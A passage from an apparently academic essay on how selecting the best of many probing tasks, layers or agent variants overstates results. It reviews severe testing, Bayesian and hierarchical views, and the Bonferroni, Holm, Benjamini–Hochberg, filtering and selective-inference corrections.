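Other studies also report small effects, but their checks are limited. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) compares ordinary and nested cross-validation for a probe that predicts whether a model's answers are correct. The ordinary AUC was 0.005 higher for one model and 0.026 lower for another, and the paper concludes that its scores are unbiased. However, the ordinary version used a fixed number of dimensions, so it left out the step that would inflate the scores, which is choosing the number that scores best. The AUCs also have margins of error of 0.04 to 0.05, large enough to hide a bias of 0.01 or 0.02.

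In *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026), the probe's score at the chosen layer, measured as a partial correlation, was lower on a separate test split than on the validation data in 9 of 12 models. The average change in either direction was 4.3% of the score, so any optimism was probably modest. The paper argues that choosing the layer adds little because the three best layers differ by less than 0.015, but this is weaker evidence, since the three highest scores out of many tend to be close together even when they are highest by chance.

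### What makes the effect large or small

Three things matter most: the number of test items, the number of options, and how much the options really differ. Hu and Tang's model combines them. Suppose the true scores of K options follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, and each measured score has an independent error with standard deviation e. The highest measured score then exceeds that option's true score by an average of

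κ_K × e² / √(s² + e²).

If all the options are equally good, s is zero and the formula reduces to κ_K × e, the one used above for 40 null tasks. If the options differ a lot in quality, the one with the best score is more likely to be really good, and luck accounts for less of its lead.

With 40 tasks and 200 items each, the overstatement is 0.076 if all the tasks have the same true accuracy and about 0.025 if their true accuracies have a standard deviation of 0.10. With 1,000 items each, the figures fall to 0.034 and 0.005. Five times as many items therefore roughly halves the overstatement when the true accuracies are equal, but cuts it by almost four-fifths when they differ widely.

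Using more items also reduces the overstatement at a gate. Suppose a task again has a true accuracy of 0.55, and the gate passes 5% of null tasks. With 200 items, the pass mark is about 0.56, and the task's average score when it passes is 0.58. With 1,000 items, the pass mark drops to 0.53, the task passes more than 90% of the time, and its average score when it passes is 0.552.

Hu and Tang measured the effect of test size in a different setting, where language models repeatedly rewrote their own instructions and kept any rewrite that scored better on a small set of items. They compared the improvement on those items with the improvement on 600 others. After 11 to 20 rounds, the small set overstated the improvement by an average of 13.6 points if it had 16 items, 7.2 points if it had 64, and 1.7 points if it had 256. Each run reused the same items in every round, so the overstatement could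 build up, as it wouldn't in a single choice.

The number of options matters less than one might expect, particularly when they share test items. Viakhirev and colleagues took eight set-ups of one language model, which differed in prompt and amount of randomness, and repeatedly picked the highest scorer using 64 test items. When all eight answered the same 64 items, the winning score exceeded the true accuracy of the best set-up by 1.1 to 3.1 points, depending on the benchmark. When each answered its own 8 items, the excess was 6.9 to 18.9 points.

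Having only 8 items instead of 64 makes each standard error 2.8 times as large, which accounts for much of the gap. Sharing items also reduces the overstatement, because an easy batch raises all eight scores together without favoring any of them. The same applies to layers, which researchers normally probe on the same examples. Different probing tasks usually have their own test sets, so choosing the best of 12 tasks will tend to overstate the winner's score more than choosing the best of 12 layers, unless the tasks differ more in true signal strength.

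Real differences between options reduce the overstatement more slowly than one might expect. Smith and Winkler calculated the effect for three options with evenly spaced true values, and in 2007 they corrected figures that had been much too low. When the true values are equal, the chosen option's estimate is too high by 0.85 standard errors on average. When each option is one standard error better than the next, the estimate is still too high by 0.54 (the original paper gave 0.22). The excess falls to 0.21 at a spacing of two standard errors and 0.07 at three.

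### Coding agents that led their screens

*Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (Nguyen, 2026) gives an example in which the test was small and the options may have barely differed. Nguyen tried three times to improve a coding agent, a program that uses a language model to fix problems in software. Each time, Nguyen ran several variants and the unchanged agent twice on the same 48 tasks, picked the variant that solved the most, and tested it against the unchanged agent on new tasks. The table gives the results in percentage points, and the average lead the best variant would have had if no variant differed from the unchanged agent.

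| Variants in the screen | Lead of the best variant | Expected lead if none differed | Gain on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | +6.2 | 2.4 | −0.35 |
| 2 | +1.0 | 1.2 | −0.39 |
| 2 | +5.2 | 1.2 | +4.10 |

The average lead was 4.1 points in the screens, but the average gain on new tasks was 1.1 points. The one variant that kept most of its lead had a p-value of 0.04 on the new tasks, above the 0.025 threshold Nguyen had set in advance.

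Selection explains only part of the drop. The variant that led by 6.2 points lost 6.6 points on the new tasks, while choosing the best of five would add 2.4 points on average. Even if no variant differed from the unchanged agent, a 6.2-point lead would occur about 9% of the time. The new tasks may also have suited the variants less well.

All five variants beat the unchanged agent in the first screen, but this is weaker evidence that the changes helped than five independent comparisons would be, because all five leads depended on the same score for the unchanged agent. When that score is low, every variant's lead increases. The unchanged agent solved 19 of its 96 runs in that screen, compared with 21 and 20 in the other two.

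The unchanged agent failed 34 of the 48 screening tasks in all six of its runs, so the differences between variants came mostly from the other 14. Nguyen estimates that ranking the variants reliably would take about 830 runs of each instead of 96.

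## Should the number of tasks tried change what a survivor shows?

Suppose two researchers, Ana and Ben, probe the same network for verb tense on the same 100 test sentences, and both get 59 right. Ana tested nothing else. Ben tested 40 tasks with 100 items each, and tense was the only one that passed. Both scores have a p-value of 0.044, but Ana and Ben may not have equally good evidence that the network represents tense.

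Philosophers have long disagreed about whether the way someone arrives at a hypothesis affects how well the evidence supports it. Mayo and Cox (2006), in *Frequentist statistics as a theory of inductive inference*, name Mill and Keynes among those who thought it doesn't, and Whewell and Peirce among those who thought it does.

### Severe testing

Mayo and Cox side with Whewell and Peirce. They hold that data are strong evidence against a null hypothesis only if the procedure would very probably have given a less striking result had that hypothesis been true. If the network has no tense signal, Ana's procedure gives a score below 59 about 96% of the time. Ben tried 40 tasks and reported what passed. If all 40 are null and independent, at least one reaches 59 about 84% of the time, so Ben would have got a less striking result only 16% of the time.

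Under what Mayo calls severe testing, a claim is well tested only if the procedure would probably have exposed it as false if it were false. Ana's claim has passed a fairly severe test and Ben's has not, even though the scores are identical. Mayo and Cox compare someone who searches as Ben did to a marksman who fires at a wall and then draws the target around the holes. They stress that the high error rate matters for the present case as well as for future studies, because it shows how badly this search separates real effects from chance.

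When an experiment studies several factors at once, Mayo and Cox read each factor's p-value in the ordinary way, because each concerns a separate question. The problem comes from dropping most of the questions and keeping the ones with the smallest p-values, not from running many tests. By this reasoning, Ben could report all 40 tasks with their ordinary p-values, but couldn't report the tense task alone.

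In some searches, earlier failures strengthen the result. Suppose the police compare a DNA sample from a crime with the people in a database, one at a time, until they find a match. Each non-match almost rules out one suspect, and someone must have left the sample, so a match is more convincing after many failures. Ben's 39 failures don't strengthen his result in this way, because there may be no signal in any of the 40 tasks.

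Rubin rejects the severe-testing argument. The 84% is the probability that at least one of 40 null tasks passes, while the probability that the tense task passes if it is null is still about 4%. Rubin calls applying the first figure to tense alone a fallacy of division. If a laboratory tests 20 athletes for drugs and announces only the positive result, that athlete's test is as accurate as it would have been if no one else had been tested. Rubin also points out that the number of tests can be impossible to determine. If tense had failed, Ben might have tried a 41st task, so nobody knows how many tests a repeat of the study would include.

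Lazic (2021), in *Why multiple hypothesis test corrections provide poor control of false positives*, describes a version of this difficulty that spans research groups. More than 2,000 publications use data from one Alzheimer's project, and even if every group corrects for its own tests, none can correct for everyone else's. Groups that probe the same public language model have much the same problem.

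Rubin is right that the search leaves the accuracy of each test unchanged. But the probability that an athlete who tests positive took drugs depends on both the accuracy of the test and how common drug use is among the athletes tested.

### The same likelihood, a different prior

A Bayesian analysis separates the likelihood, which is the probability of the data under each hypothesis, from the prior, which is the probability that tense has signal before anyone looks at its score. A score of 59 is about 5 times as probable if the probe's true accuracy is 60% as if it is 50%, and no other true accuracy gives a ratio above 5.1. This ratio is the same for Ana and Ben, so the other 39 tasks can matter only through the prior.

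If s is the share of tasks in the pool with real signal, Bayes' rule gives

P(real, given a pass) = s × power / (s × power + (1 − s) × level).

If 10% of tasks are real and the test has 80% power and a 5% significance level, as in the earlier example of 40 tasks, the expected share of survivors that are real is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.045), or 64%.

The number of tasks doesn't appear in the formula, so a pool of 400 tasks with 40 real ones also gives 64%. The figure drops if a researcher enlarges the pool with tasks that are unlikely to be real. It is 14% if only 4 of the 400 are real, and 94% if half are.

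The 64% is also an average over every task that passes, including those with very high scores, whereas the tense task only just passed. If real tasks have a true accuracy of 60%, a score of exactly 59 multiplies the odds that a task is real by 5, which raises a 10% prior to only 36%.

Researchers seldom know the share of real tasks, but the other results can help them estimate it. Scott and Berger (2010), in *Bayes and empirical-Bayes multiplicity adjustment in the variable-selection problem*, studied how to choose which of many variables help predict an outcome. The Bayes factor between two models, which measures how strongly the data favour one over the other, doesn't change when researchers add more candidate variables. Protection against false positives therefore has to come from the prior. Giving every variable an independent 50% chance of being real offers no protection, because in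 a large pool it means being nearly certain that about half the variables are real.

Scott and Berger instead treat the share as unknown and let the data inform it. In a simulation with 10 real variables, they added 1, 10, 40 and then 90 noise variables. With the fixed 50% prior, 0, 2, 5 and 10 of the noise variables came out as more likely real than not. With the share treated as unknown, the counts were 0, 1, 0 and 0. The probabilities for some real variables also fell, and for one of middling strength the drop was from 91% to 34% as the noise variables increased.

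The same method can be applied to Ana and Ben. Suppose they treat every share from 0 to 1 as equally likely at the start, and use only whether each task passed a gate with 80% power and a 5% level. Ana's single pass then gives a 94% probability that tense is real. For Ben, who had one pass and 39 failures, the probability is

∫ 0.8s(0.95 − 0.75s)³⁹ ds / ∫ (0.05 + 0.75s)(0.95 − 0.75s)³⁹ ds ≈ 0.34,

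with both integrals running from 0 to 1. A task passes with probability 0.05 + 0.75s and fails with probability 0.95 − 0.75s. Ben's figure is low because two passes would be expected in a pool with no real tasks at all, and he got one. If 10 of the 40 had passed, each would have about an 85% chance of being real.

So the Bayesian can agree that Ana and Ben should draw different conclusions, but the reason is that Ben knows about 39 failures that Ana doesn't. If Ana reads Ben's results and regards tense as a typical member of his pool, her probability also falls to 34%. On the severe-testing account, her test remains more severe than his whatever she reads. The Bayesian answer seems better for a reader who has all the results, since it doesn't depend on who ran the test. But it assumes that tense is typical of the pool. If there was a good reason to expect a tense signal, the prior should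 be higher for both researchers.

### When selection leaves the posterior unchanged

The statistician Philip Dawid made a stronger claim in 1994. He argued that a quantity's posterior, its probability distribution given the data, is the same whether the researcher chose the quantity in advance or because of the data, since the posterior already takes all the data into account.

Senn (2008), in *A Note Concerning a Selection “Paradox” of Dawid’s*, considered drugs whose true effects follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and whose measurements add an error with variance 4. The best estimate of a drug's true effect is then 1/(1 + 4), or one-fifth, of its measured effect. Senn simulated ten drugs at a time and fitted a line relating true effects to measured ones. The slope was 0.19 for drugs picked at random and 0.20 for the drug with the highest measurement in each ten. That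 highest measurement is far too high on average, but so is an equally high measurement of a randomly picked drug, and the Bayesian estimate reduces both by four-fifths.

This works because the prior is fully known and the true effects are independent under it, so the results for the other nine drugs add no information about the tenth. But if the drugs share an unknown average effect, the other results are informative about each drug.

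Senn also gives a formula for drugs whose effects share an uncertain average. Suppose the measurement error has a variance of 0.5, the best drug's measured effect is 3 and the others average 1. If the effects are independent, the estimate for the best drug is 2. If three-quarters of the prior variance comes from uncertainty about the shared average, the estimate is 1.78 with four other drugs and 1.67 with 99. If only a quarter does, the estimate with four other drugs is slightly higher than 2, at 2.08. The formula uses the number of other drugs and their average, but not the fact that this drug had the highest measurement.

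A poorly chosen prior can bring back the winner's curse. A Bayesian who assumes that true accuracies might lie almost anywhere will hardly adjust the scores, and will report the best of 40 almost unchanged. Senn (2012), in *A Paradox of Prior Probabilities*, observes that priors of this kind are "infinitely informative about themselves". Here the prior amounts to certainty that the 40 true accuracies are widely spread, even though it looks modest. If they are actually bunched near 50%, the reported score will be too high.

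Dawid's argument also requires the analysis to include all the relevant data. *Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters* (2008) describes an example by Mandel and Rinott, who estimate a success rate only when an experiment has at least two successes. Selection makes no difference if each experiment has its own rate, drawn afresh from the prior, but it does if all the experiments share one rate. Choosing among 40 different tasks can resemble the first case. Testing tense on 40 fresh samples and reporting only the best result resembles the second, because the 39 omitted results are also evidence about tense.

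### Shrinking scores towards the pool

So far the question has been whether a task is real. Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009), in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, think this is often the wrong question, because true effects are rarely exactly zero. They worry more about getting an effect's size or direction wrong. Their remedy is a hierarchical model, which estimates all the effects together and pulls each estimate towards the group average. If μ is the average true score in the pool, τ the standard deviation of the true scores, y the observed score and e its standard error, the estimate is

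(μ/τ² + y/e²) / (1/τ² + 1/e²).

Ben's tense score is 0.59, with a standard error of 0.05. If the true scores in his pool average 0.51 with a standard deviation of 0.03, the estimate of its true score is 0.53. If they average 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.10, the estimate stays at 0.59, which is close to the pool's average.

Gelman and colleagues tested a hierarchical model on simulated coaching programmes in eight schools, where the true effects varied much less than the measurement errors. They compared every pair of schools. The usual method found at least one significant difference in 47% of 1,000 simulations, and only 63% of all its significant differences had the right sign. The hierarchical model found at least one in 5% of simulations, and 89% of its significant differences had the right sign. When the true effects varied twice as much, the hierarchical model found more significant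 differences, and 96% had the right sign.

The method assumes that the effects come from one distribution. That is reasonable for eight schools running the same kind of programme, but less so for a pool of probing tasks that might include tense, sentiment and the state of a chess game. If 36 tasks have no signal and 4 have a strong one, a single normal distribution describes them badly, and the model may pull the estimates for those 4 too far down. Scott and Berger's model suits that pool better because it allows some effects to be exactly zero.

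Gelman and colleagues also accept that ordinary corrections can be reasonable when nearly all the effects are tiny. One of their examples is a study that found 52% girls among the children of very attractive parents, against 44% for other parents. True differences in sex ratio are usually below one percentage point. Gelman and colleagues count 20 comparisons the researcher could plausibly have made, and the study's p-value of 0.015 would not be significant after correcting for that many.

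### Rothman's case against adjustment

Some researchers object to any adjustment for the number of tests. The epidemiologist Rothman (1990) argued in *No adjustments are needed for multiple comparisons* that a true null hypothesis has a 5% chance of rejection whether a researcher tests one hypothesis or a billion, and that adjustment reduces false positives only by missing more real effects. He also thought that adjustment rests on a "universal null hypothesis" that chance is the first explanation for whatever we observe, whereas science assumes that nature follows regular laws. Savitz and Olshan (1995), in *Multiple Comparisons and Related Issues in the Interpretation of Epidemiologic Data*, similarly complain that people doubt findings because of their context instead of the methods that produced them.

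Frane (2020), in *Misguided Opposition to Multiplicity Adjustment Remains a Problem*, answers that adjusting for multiple tests doesn't require believing the universal null hypothesis, because two true null hypotheses in a study are enough to nearly double the chance of a false positive. Frane also rejects the objection that adjustment reduces power, since a looser cutoff always finds more real effects, even with a single test, and the proper remedy is a larger sample. Frane grants that deciding which tests to count together is partly subjective, but argues that it is no more arbitrary than choosing a sample size or a cutoff.

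Frane also criticises a later remark by Rothman, that adjustment is easier to defend in studies of psychic phenomena than in studies of drugs, where we expect real effects. In Frane's view, adjustment depends on how many associations someone tests, not on how plausible they are. That is true of the standard corrections, but Bayes' rule partly supports Rothman. A task that passes an unadjusted test has a 94% chance of having a real effect when half the tasks have one, but only a 14% chance when 1% do.

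For probing, the strength of Rothman's objection therefore depends on the gate. Activations carry a lot of information about the words in a sentence, so many properties can probably be predicted better than chance, and adjustment may do more harm than good at a gate that requires only better-than-chance prediction. Signal beyond what a good text classifier picks up is likely to be rarer. Rothman's argument also doesn't justify hiding results, because a 5% error rate for each null task does little to reassure a reader who sees only the tasks that passed.

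### Stating the claim before seeing the data

Ana might have another advantage. If she announced the tense hypothesis before collecting any data, she made a prediction, while Ben may have settled on tense because it fitted, which philosophers call accommodation. Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, explains that the distinction now usually concerns whether someone designed the hypothesis to fit the data, not which came first. Astronomers knew about the anomaly in Mercury's orbit long before Einstein, but it still counts as a prediction of general relativity if Einstein didn't use it to construct the theory.

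Few philosophers now think that only predictions can support a hypothesis. Dellsén shows why with a theory that has made many successful predictions. If a scientist modifies it to fit one more result, the new version accommodates all the data, so on this view it has no support, although it fits more data than the old one. A more popular view is that prediction is a sign of some other virtue. In *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, Hitchcock and Sober (2004) focus on overfitting, where a hypothesis fits the noise in the data as well as the pattern. They suggest that accommodation is defective only when it fails to guard against overfitting.

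Their view fits probing well. If Ben tries many layers and sentence lengths and then claims that layer 14 represents tense in short sentences, he has probably fitted some noise. Making all those choices inside nested cross-validation would guard against much of that risk, even if he stated the claim afterwards. Ana's announcement is useful mainly because it assures readers that she didn't tailor the claim to the scores. It would add little for someone who could watch everything she did.

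Dellsén argues that accommodation can also have an advantage, because a scientist who has already committed to a hypothesis has more motive to falsify the data than one who builds the hypothesis around them. This matters only if readers doubt that the data are genuine. In probing, they can often check this by rerunning the probe on a public model and dataset.

*State of the field* discusses a scientist who fits a theory to the data and then pretends to have predicted the result. It quotes the philosopher Michael Gardner's comparison of such a lie to fabricating results. The pretence hides information readers need to judge how much fitting took place.

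### What readers need to know about the pool

These camps disagree about what to do with the candidate pool, but under all their main approaches, a reader must know about the pool to assess the survivor. *Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity in Popper's philosophy* (2024) explains that under severe testing, the reader has to examine the whole procedure, including its unreported parts. Bayesians need the other tasks to estimate the share of real ones or the average score. Even Perneger, who opposes adjustment in *What's wrong with Bonferroni adjustments*, recommends that researchers describe which tests they ran and why.

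A Bayesian needs to know how many tasks passed as well as how many were tried, since one pass in 40 and ten passes in 40 lead to very different conclusions. Learning that a task scored highest of several can also change the estimate for that task. *Demystifying the Bias from Selective Inference* (2016) measures selection bias as the difference between two estimates, one using only the task's score and the other also using the fact that it was the highest. If the tasks share an unknown average, the second estimate is lower, because the other tasks must all have scored less.

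Rubin agrees only in part. Suppose a researcher finds that green jelly beans are linked to acne, hides null results for 19 other colours, and concludes that jelly beans cause acne. Rubin accepts that the hidden results can bias this broader conclusion, but only if they are relevant to it and count as evidence of no effect. Null results from weak tests might not be evidence for or against an effect.

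Each of Ben's 39 failures is weak evidence by itself, since a 100-item test would usually miss a true accuracy of 55%. Together they contain 3,900 test items, so the standard error of their average score is about 0.008. Ben could therefore use his unreported tasks to estimate quite precisely how close the pool is to chance on average, though not to identify which of them are null.

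## Which corrections work, and over how many tasks?

A reader who knows how many tasks a study tried can correct a surviving task's p-value for the search. The three most common corrections use that number to make the cutoff stricter, and they differ in how many false positives they tolerate.

### Bonferroni, Holm and Benjamini–Hochberg

Suppose a study tests eight tasks and gets the p-values below, listed from smallest to largest. Five are below 0.05 before correction. The other columns give each method's cutoff for that p-value.

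| p-value | Bonferroni cutoff | Holm cutoff | Benjamini–Hochberg cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0063 | 0.0063 | 0.0063 |
| 0.007 | 0.0063 | 0.0071 | 0.0125 |
| 0.020 | 0.0063 | 0.0083 | 0.0188 |
| 0.024 | 0.0063 | 0.0100 | 0.0250 |
| 0.040 | 0.0063 | 0.0125 | 0.0313 |
| 0.21 | 0.0063 | 0.0167 | 0.0375 |
| 0.48 | 0.0063 | 0.0250 | 0.0438 |
| 0.83 | 0.0063 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |
| **Tasks that pass** | 1 | 2 | 4 |

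Bonferroni divides the cutoff by the number of tests, so a task passes only if its p-value is at most 0.05/8, and only the first task passes. Each null task has at most a 0.05/8 chance of passing, and there are at most eight of them, so the chance that any passes is at most 0.05, however strongly the tests depend on one another.

Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/8, the next with 0.05/7, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. Here the second task narrowly passes, because its p-value of 0.007 is below 0.05/7 (about 0.0071).

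Holm's method also keeps the family-wise error rate at or below 0.05. Suppose k of the tasks are null. When the procedure reaches the first null task, all k null tasks are still on the list, so the cutoff is at most 0.05/k. A false positive is possible only if at least one of the k null p-values is that low, which has a probability of at most 0.05. Holm passes every task that Bonferroni passes, and sometimes more, so the main reason to use Bonferroni is that it's simpler.

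The Benjamini–Hochberg method controls the false discovery rate instead. It compares the i-th smallest of m p-values with a cutoff of 0.05 × i/m, finds the largest p-value that meets its cutoff, and passes that task and every task with a smaller p-value. The third task misses its own cutoff but passes because the fourth meets its cutoff.

The formula comes from a simple estimate. If every task with a p-value below u passes, at most m × u null tasks pass on average. If i tasks pass in total, the share of false positives among them is therefore about m × u/i, which is at most 0.05 when u is at most 0.05 × i/m. Zeevi, Astashenko and Benjamini (2020), in *Ignored evident multiplicity harms replicability*, explain that this looser standard is appealing because two false positives are tolerable among 50 discoveries but not among four.

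The Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee holds when the tests are independent or have some kinds of positive dependence. A version by Benjamini and Yekutieli allows any dependence, but for m tests it divides each cutoff by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m. For eight tests the sum is 2.72, so only the first task would pass.

The choice between the two error rates matters more when other gates follow. If a list from Holm's method has no false positives, neither does any shorter list drawn from it, so later gates can't weaken the guarantee. They can weaken the guarantee of Benjamini–Hochberg. Its list might contain 40 tasks, 2 of them false positives, and a later gate could keep only 4 tasks, including both false positives. Van Iterson, Boer and Menezes (2010), in *Filtering, FDR and power*, give the same warning to biologists who shorten a corrected list of genes by picking the largest effects.

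### Correcting over the survivors alone

A common mistake is to count only the tasks that survived. In the earlier example of 40 tasks, 36 of them null, an average of five pass the first gate at 0.05. Suppose the researchers apply Bonferroni to those five, using the same p-values and a cutoff of 0.05/5 = 0.01. The chance that at least one null task passes is then

1 − 0.99³⁶ ≈ 30%.

With a cutoff of 0.05/40 = 0.00125, the chance that at least one of the 36 null tasks passes is 1 − 0.99875³⁶, or 4.4%. All 36 had a chance to produce a p-value below 0.01, and dropping the tasks that didn't leaves the remaining p-values unchanged.

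Benjamini–Hochberg does even worse when applied to the five survivors. Its cutoff for the largest of five p-values is 0.05 × 5/5 = 0.05, and the first gate already required every survivor's p-value to be below 0.05. All five pass, so the correction has no effect, even though the researchers can truthfully report that they applied it.

Dividing the cutoff by the correct count, 40, lowers power considerably. In the normal calculation used earlier, a real task with 80% power at a cutoff of 0.05 has 56% power at 0.01 (dividing by five) and only 30% at 0.00125 (dividing by 40). Restoring 80% power at 0.00125 takes about 2.4 times as many test items, which gives researchers a reason to prefer dividing by five.

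The number of tests should include every task in the candidate pool at every layer where it could have passed. With 40 tasks and 12 layers, there are 480 tests, and the Bonferroni cutoff falls to about 0.0001.

Researchers often fail to correct even for the tests that readers can see. Zeevi and colleagues counted the tests evident in 100 psychology papers, each with one result selected for attempted replication. The papers averaged 77.7 tests each, ranging from 5 to 730. Only eight made any correction, and none corrected for all its tests. One paper, on whether thoughts of cleanliness affect moral judgement, had two experiments that each compared seven scores for ten emotions, making 140 comparisons. It reported six p-values, all below 0.05, but chance alone would produce about seven p-values that low in 140 comparisons. Two attempts to replicate the paper failed.

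Zeevi and colleagues then corrected 88 of the original results and compared them with the replications. Of the 67 results that remained significant, 31 replicated, compared with only one of the 21 that lost significance. The correction therefore removed 20 of the 56 results that failed to replicate and one of the 32 that replicated.

This is good but limited evidence that correcting for visible tests is worth the loss of power. More than half of the corrected results still failed to replicate, possibly because the correction can't account for tests that nobody reported. Zeevi and colleagues also had to decide how to group each paper's tests after the replication results were public. Any stricter cutoff would tend to remove weaker results, so a uniform cutoff might have done nearly as well.

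One paper used TreeBH, a hierarchical version of Benjamini–Hochberg, on three analyses of seven tests each. The result of interest had p = 0.0172, which isn't significant in a single correction over all 21 tests. TreeBH first tests each analysis as a whole, and all three passed. It then corrects within each group of seven, where this p-value was the third smallest, giving 0.0172 × 7/3 = 0.040. The result later replicated. If only some groups pass the first level, TreeBH makes the second level proportionally stricter.

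The hypotheses in a probing study form a natural tree, with tasks at the first level and layers at the second. Researchers could first test 40 tasks, using one p-value per task that combines all its layers. If five tasks passed, they would then test the layers within each of those five, correcting for multiple layers at a level of 0.05 × 5/40, or 0.00625, instead of 0.05. A task with no signal in any layer would rarely reach this second step.

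### Filtering first and correcting afterwards

After some gates, a correction can legitimately count only the tasks that survived. In *Independent filtering increases detection power for high-throughput experiments*, Bourgon, Gentleman and Huber (2010) require, as Guo and Romano do for ignoring a screen, that the filter be independent of the test statistic when the null hypothesis is true. A correction over the remaining hypotheses is then accurate, because those the filter removed can't become false positives.

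They tested this on the activity of 12,625 genes in 79 leukaemia patients, 37 of whom had a particular mutation. They wanted to find the genes whose activity differed between patients with and without the mutation. They first removed genes whose activity varied little across all patients, ignoring who had the mutation, and then ran a t-test on each remaining gene. At a false discovery rate of 10%, this gave up to 50% more discoveries than testing every gene.

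Removing half the genes at random cut the discoveries roughly in half, so having fewer tests did not by itself increase discoveries. Filtering by average activity was also valid, but it removed many genes with real differences, and it gave fewer discoveries than no filter when it removed more than a quarter of the genes. A useful filter must be unrelated to the test statistic where the null hypothesis is true and related to it where there is a real difference.

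A minimum test-set size is the probing gate most likely to meet the condition. *RNA-Seq workflow*, a guide to analysing gene activity, similarly recommends excluding genes with very low counts before correcting, because they are so noisy that a test has almost no chance of detecting a difference. If 20 of 40 probing tasks have test sets too small to detect anything, dropping them doubles Bonferroni's cutoff for the rest, from 0.00125 to 0.0025. The power to detect a real effect on a remaining task then rises from 30% to 37%. Researchers must set the minimum without looking at which tasks it would keep.

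The label-quality gate is also likely to qualify if the people who check the labels haven't seen the probe's predictions. It wouldn't qualify if they found bad labels by looking at the probe's mistakes, because correcting or dropping those items raises the probe's score. The competence gate is less certain to qualify. If researchers score the network's answers and the probe on the same items, answers that match the labels by chance can help a null task pass both gates. Scoring them on separate items would be safer.

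Gates on the probe's score don't meet the condition when they use the same test items as the final test. Van Iterson and colleagues studied a similar filter in gene studies, the fold-change filter, which keeps genes with a large difference between the two groups' averages. The t-test measures the same difference. In 1,000 simulated datasets, they set the false discovery rate at 5% with Benjamini–Hochberg. The actual rate rose above 5% as the fold-change filter removed more genes, but stayed close to 5% with filters based on overall variance or average activity. They found the same pattern in real leukaemia data.

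Van Iterson and colleagues also describe a published study that used a fold-change filter to extend its list from 22 genes to 65, with a stated false discovery rate of 5% for both lists. A separate laboratory method confirmed 26 of the 33 genes tested from the longer list. They put that list's actual false discovery rate at between 11% and 20%. The 11% figure assumes that the seven genes that failed the test were the only false positives among all 65.

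A filter that ignores the labels can still fail. Bourgon and colleagues give the example of sorting patients into two clusters by gene activity, keeping the genes that differ most between the clusters, and then testing those genes for differences between patients with and without a mutation. If the mutation strongly affects many genes, the clusters will match the two patient groups and the filter will be the same as the test. Probe researchers could make this mistake by keeping only the layers where activations form two clear clusters.

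A filter can also distort the results of a method that relies on estimates from the whole pool. Some t-tests for genes estimate the typical variance across all genes, and removing the least variable genes beforehand made the tests' p-values too small. The hierarchical models that shrink each score towards the pool's average would have a similar problem if researchers fitted them only to tasks that had passed a score gate.

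Bourgon and colleagues and van Iterson and colleagues disagree about whether filtering is worth it. Van Iterson and colleagues found that the filters that kept the error rate accurate added little power or even reduced it, and advise against filtering in general. But on their real data they used the kind of t-test that Bourgon and colleagues warn against combining with a variance filter. The benefit probably depends on how many hopeless hypotheses the filter can remove, so filtering would help somewhat in a pool with many tiny test sets but hardly at all if the tasks were similar in size.

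To check a doubtful filter, Van Iterson and colleagues shuffle the group labels, apply the filter, and see whether the remaining p-values are still spread evenly between 0 and 1. In their simulation, this check detected the fold-change filter's bias even when the filter removed only 10% of the genes.

### Correcting for the selection itself

When a gate isn't independent of the final test, another option is to recalculate the p-value to allow for the gate, which is called selective inference. *Valid F-screening in linear regression* applies this to regression, which predicts an outcome from several variables, with a coefficient for each. Many researchers first run an F-test of whether any coefficient differs from zero, and look at the individual coefficients only if that test is significant. The paper traces the advice to do this to R. A. Fisher in 1935.

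With a single variable, the overall test and the test of the coefficient are the same, so every reported null is a false positive. A Bonferroni correction for the two tests doubles the p-value, but half the reported nulls are still false positives, because null p-values that passed the first test are spread evenly between 0 and 0.05 and half of them are below 0.025. The researchers would have to multiply the p-value by 20 to bring the share down to 5%.

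Bonferroni controls the family-wise error rate across all datasets, not the error rate among those that pass the overall test. In the paper's example, 100 researchers each collect data in which no variable has any effect. Five of them get a significant overall test and go on to look at the coefficient, which four of them also find significant. Only those five made any error, so the family-wise error rate is 5%, but 80% of those who looked at the coefficient were wrong about it. In simulations with three null variables, Bonferroni and two other standard corrections all gave too many small p-values among the datasets that passed the overall test.

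A conditional p-value corrects for selection bias by comparing the result only with null datasets that also pass the gate. When the second test repeats a gate with a cutoff of 0.05, the conditional p-value is p/0.05, so a p-value of 0.03 becomes 0.6.

The calculation is harder with several variables, because the other coefficients affect the chance of passing the overall test and nobody knows their true values. The paper removes them by also holding fixed two features of the data: a, the total variation in the outcome, and d, the part of it that the other variables explain. The conditional p-value is then

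P( W/Z ≥ r | (aW + dZ) / ((a − d)Z) ≥ c ).

W and Z are independent chi-squared variables. W represents the variation that the tested coefficient explains, and Z represents the variation left unexplained. Their observed ratio is r, and c is the threshold for passing the overall test. A computer can draw many pairs of W and Z, discard those that fail the overall test, and count how many of the rest have a ratio of at least r.

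If the other variables explain enough to pass the overall test by themselves, no draws are discarded and the p-value doesn't change. If the tested coefficient is needed to pass, the p-value can rise a lot. The paper shows both cases with published data on 826 people in three age groups. For depression scores, the overall test had p = 0.003. The difference between people under 65 and those aged 65 to 84 also had an ordinary p-value of 0.003, but its conditional p-value was 0.118. For a test of mental function, where the groups differed much more, the p-values stayed below 0.001.

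The correction is needed only if the researchers would have reported nothing after a non-significant overall test. The depression study's researchers didn't say what they would have done, so *Valid F-screening in linear regression* assumes for its example that they would have reported nothing.

A conditional p-value accounts for the gate, but the number of survivors still needs a correction. Suppose a reader knows that five independent tasks passed a gate at 0.05 and that their p-values come from the same data, but not how many tasks the researchers tried. The reader can divide each p-value by 0.05 and apply Bonferroni over the five, which gives a cutoff of 0.0005 for the original p-values. With 36 null tasks, the chance of a false positive at that cutoff is about 1.8%.

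This is stricter than the 0.00125 cutoff available to a reader who knows there were 40 tasks. In the list of eight tasks above, the smallest p-value, 0.001, passes Bonferroni over all eight, but its conditional p-value, 0.02, fails Bonferroni over the five survivors. A reader who doesn't know the size of the pool can therefore miss a result that full reporting would have supported.

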